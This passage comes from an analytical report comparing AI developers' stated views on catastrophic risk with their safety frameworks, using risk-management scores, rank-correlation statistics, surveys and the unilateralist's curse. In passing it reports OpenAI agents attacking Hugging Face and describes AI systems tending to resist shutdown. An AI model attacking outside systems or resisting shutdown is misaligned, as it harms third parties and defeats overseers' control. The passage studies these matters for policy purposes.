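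These positions don't conflict, because a model could break into a computer whether or not it was conscious. Suleyman has never argued that models are too weak to be dangerous. If anything, his view of consciousness supports the strict code. According to TechSpot, he thinks that teaching models in training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. Someone who thought a model could suffer might also hesitate to shut it down, but Suleyman doesn't have that reason to hesitate. Microsoft is therefore not a counterexample, since a person can doubt that models are conscious and still think they are dangerous.

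The code is so far another stated view, and it is harder to know whether it will affect conduct. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it published it in September 2026, and it intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft's published framework gives some older evidence, and its profile is almost the reverse of xAI's. The scores below come from Stelling and colleagues.

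| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Median of twelve companies | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

xAI describes dangers better than most companies. Its score for modelling how a catastrophe might happen was second only to Meta's, but it came last of the twelve for reducing risks. Microsoft shared last place for identifying risks and came third for reducing them. In these two companies, talking about danger and planning for it are separate skills. An observer who wanted to know how well either would protect its models could learn more from its existing security practices than from its leader's speeches.

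### Apple and the Chinese developers

Apple fits the prediction, since its researchers wrote the sceptical papers on reasoning and it has no framework among the twelve. But those papers are not company policy, and Apple has concentrated on models for its own products, including one of about three billion parameters that runs on a phone. A company whose models are far behind the most capable ones has little to cover in a frontier framework, so Apple might have done the same even if its researchers had reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning.

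DeepSeek's silence is also hard to interpret. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese government had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Liang may not be free to speak, so we can't infer from his silence how worried he is.

China's binding rules also affect companies' conduct by requiring providers to assess the security of their services before launch, label AI-generated content, and remove and report illegal content. No binding national rule covers catastrophic risks from the most capable models. DeepSeek could comply with every government requirement and still fail an index that gives most of its credit for voluntary documents. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce this problem, but they still criticised the "complete passivity" of companies that left the subject to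 the government.

Z.ai is a clearer mismatch than DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. The company also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but has not done so. Mistral broke the same promise, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", so its conduct matches his opinions. Adding Z.ai, Mistral and Alibaba to the first row of the count gives ten matches out of eleven.

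### What eight companies can show

To test the prediction more precisely, a researcher could rank the companies by how much danger their leaders see, rank them again by the strength of their safeguards, and calculate how closely the two lists agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and there are *n* companies, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

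Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the lists are in the same order, −1 if they are in opposite orders, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With eight companies, the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/84.

Two short lists often agree to some extent by chance. For eight companies, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a single exception can keep it below that. Suppose seven companies were in the same order on both lists, but xAI came first for warnings and seventh for safeguards. Its difference of six places would add 36 to the sum of squared differences, and six other companies would each shift by one place, adding another 6. The correlation would be 1 − 42/84, or 0.5.

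With only eight companies, a measured correlation of 0.5 between stated views and conduct is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in five, so failing to find a link would be weak evidence that there isn't one.

Only five companies appear in both scorecards, which rank them in the same order except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.9, but with five companies only a perfect correlation of 1 is significant at the 5% level.

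The perfect score in the first row of the count has a similar weakness. If six of the eight companies had frameworks and six had worried leaders, the two would match perfectly by chance one time in 28. That would ordinarily count as statistically significant, but whoever decides which leaders count as worried usually knows already which companies have frameworks. The companies also hire each other's staff and copy each other's documents, and most signed the same commitments in Seoul, so they provide less evidence than eight companies deciding independently would.

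### What else differs between the companies

Money, law, customers, the form of release and founding purpose could each explain some of the differences between companies. Separating these five explanations from leaders' beliefs would require six explanatory variables for eight companies, which leaves almost no data to test whether the result is a coincidence.

A small company can't pay for large teams of testers, which may account for part of the gap between Z.ai and OpenAI. A lack of money doesn't explain xAI's safeguards, since xAI has raised billions of dollars.

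Governments affect how companies release models as well as what they publish. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to. In June, according to the institute's index, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Anyone who took these limits as a sign of how dangerous the companies thought their models were would have been reading the government's opinion instead. (xAI, meanwhile, had become SpaceXAI.)

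Customers may matter in the same way. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model will probably ask how the developer tested it, while someone who uses a free chatbot probably won't. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it would have a commercial reason to publish detailed reports even if its founders weren't worried.

OpenAI's survey answers show how open release affects testing within a single company. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them further on biology and hacking to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. It did not do this for GPT-5.5, although that model was more capable. OpenAI explained that customers who reach a model only through its servers can't retrain it freely.

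A company's founding purpose is the hardest factor to separate from its leaders' beliefs. Anthropic says it started as a safety research lab, and people who worry about AI are more likely to apply there. Its leaders' views, its staff's views and its safeguards share an origin, so comparing it with other companies can't show how its safeguards would change if only its leaders changed their minds.

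### Do individuals act on what they believe?

Surveys of individuals offer far larger samples, though most measure only opinions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might fail to control. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

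Field did not ask the experts what safeguards they had built, so the survey can't show whether their practice matched their attitudes. It does suggest that people can agree with a general statement about risk without thinking much about any particular risk. An engineer who has never considered why a model might resist shutdown is unlikely to test for it, even if they sincerely say that researchers should be concerned. Familiarity may not cause concern, however, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

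In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked about practice among developers who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 more, and compared the answers with 874 reported AI incidents. Most developers knew about problems such as leaked data, biased output and misuse. Their responses to these problems ranged from thorough to minimal and were often inadequate, especially early on, when they prepared a project and chose a model.

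The developers mostly blamed a lack of clear guidance, along with poor documentation and gaps in their own knowledge. If they are right, concern doesn't produce a safeguard when people don't know what to build. But they may have preferred an explanation that put the responsibility elsewhere. The researchers contacted 667 people on Hugging Face to get 13 of the interviews, and those who agreed to spend an hour talking about their work were probably more conscientious than those who didn't. The gap between attitude and practice may therefore be wider among developers in general.

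Staff at the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures on July 29. By August 2 there were 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

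The signatories were asking for a way for everyone to slow down later and had not said that work should stop now, so helping to build the systems they might want to slow down did not necessarily contradict their concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that many people at these companies expected that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no company could risk slowing down alone. Signing was also fairly safe for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies endorsed the letter, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of conviction than if signing had put their jobs at risk.

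The letter also shows that attributing a single belief to a company can be misleading. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists xAI and Mistral among the signatories' employers. Mensch dismisses extreme risks, yet some of his staff wanted the government to prepare for them. Nobody has published how many people at each company declined to sign, so we can't tell from the letter which workforce was most worried.

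### Why one mistaken developer may be enough

Even if most developers judge their models correctly, the most optimistic one can still cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people could each act alone in a way that affects everyone, and each must guess whether doing so would do more good than harm.

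Suppose ten careful, honest developers have similar models that are too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 65%. With five developers it would be 41%, and with twenty, 88%.

The spread of beliefs therefore matters as well as the average. Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net harm, and ten developers estimate this with errors that follow a bell curve. They are right on average, and each releases its model only if it estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms.

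| Typical error (standard deviation) | Chance that a given developer releases | Chance that at least one of ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 2% | 21% |
| 1 unit | 16% | 82% |

The average belief is the same and correct in both rows, but doubling the typical error makes a harmful release about four times as likely. A survey that reported only the average opinion of AI companies would not show this difference in risk. Their public statements suggest that opinions vary widely, from Mensch's dismissal of extreme risks to Musk's fear of extinction.

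Real developers' mistakes are correlated because they read the same research and use many of the same tests. Exactly one developer is therefore less likely to go wrong, but all of them are more likely to go wrong at once, for example if a popular test fails to detect an ability. The form of release also matters, because one optimistic developer that publishes its model's weights makes the decision to release it for everyone.

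Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks, not only Meta's old one, measure risk relative to competitors. One developer's wrong judgement can therefore become the standard for the others and weaken their rules.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the group would decide. They could share their evidence, follow a majority vote or defer to an institution such as a regulator. A developer that learns that nine equally well-informed rivals have judged the same kind of model too dangerous should suspect that it is the one making the mistake. But it has to know why the others held back, because restraint due to a lack of customers or computing power is not evidence of danger. Deferring to an overly cautious group may also keep a useful model from reaching anyone.
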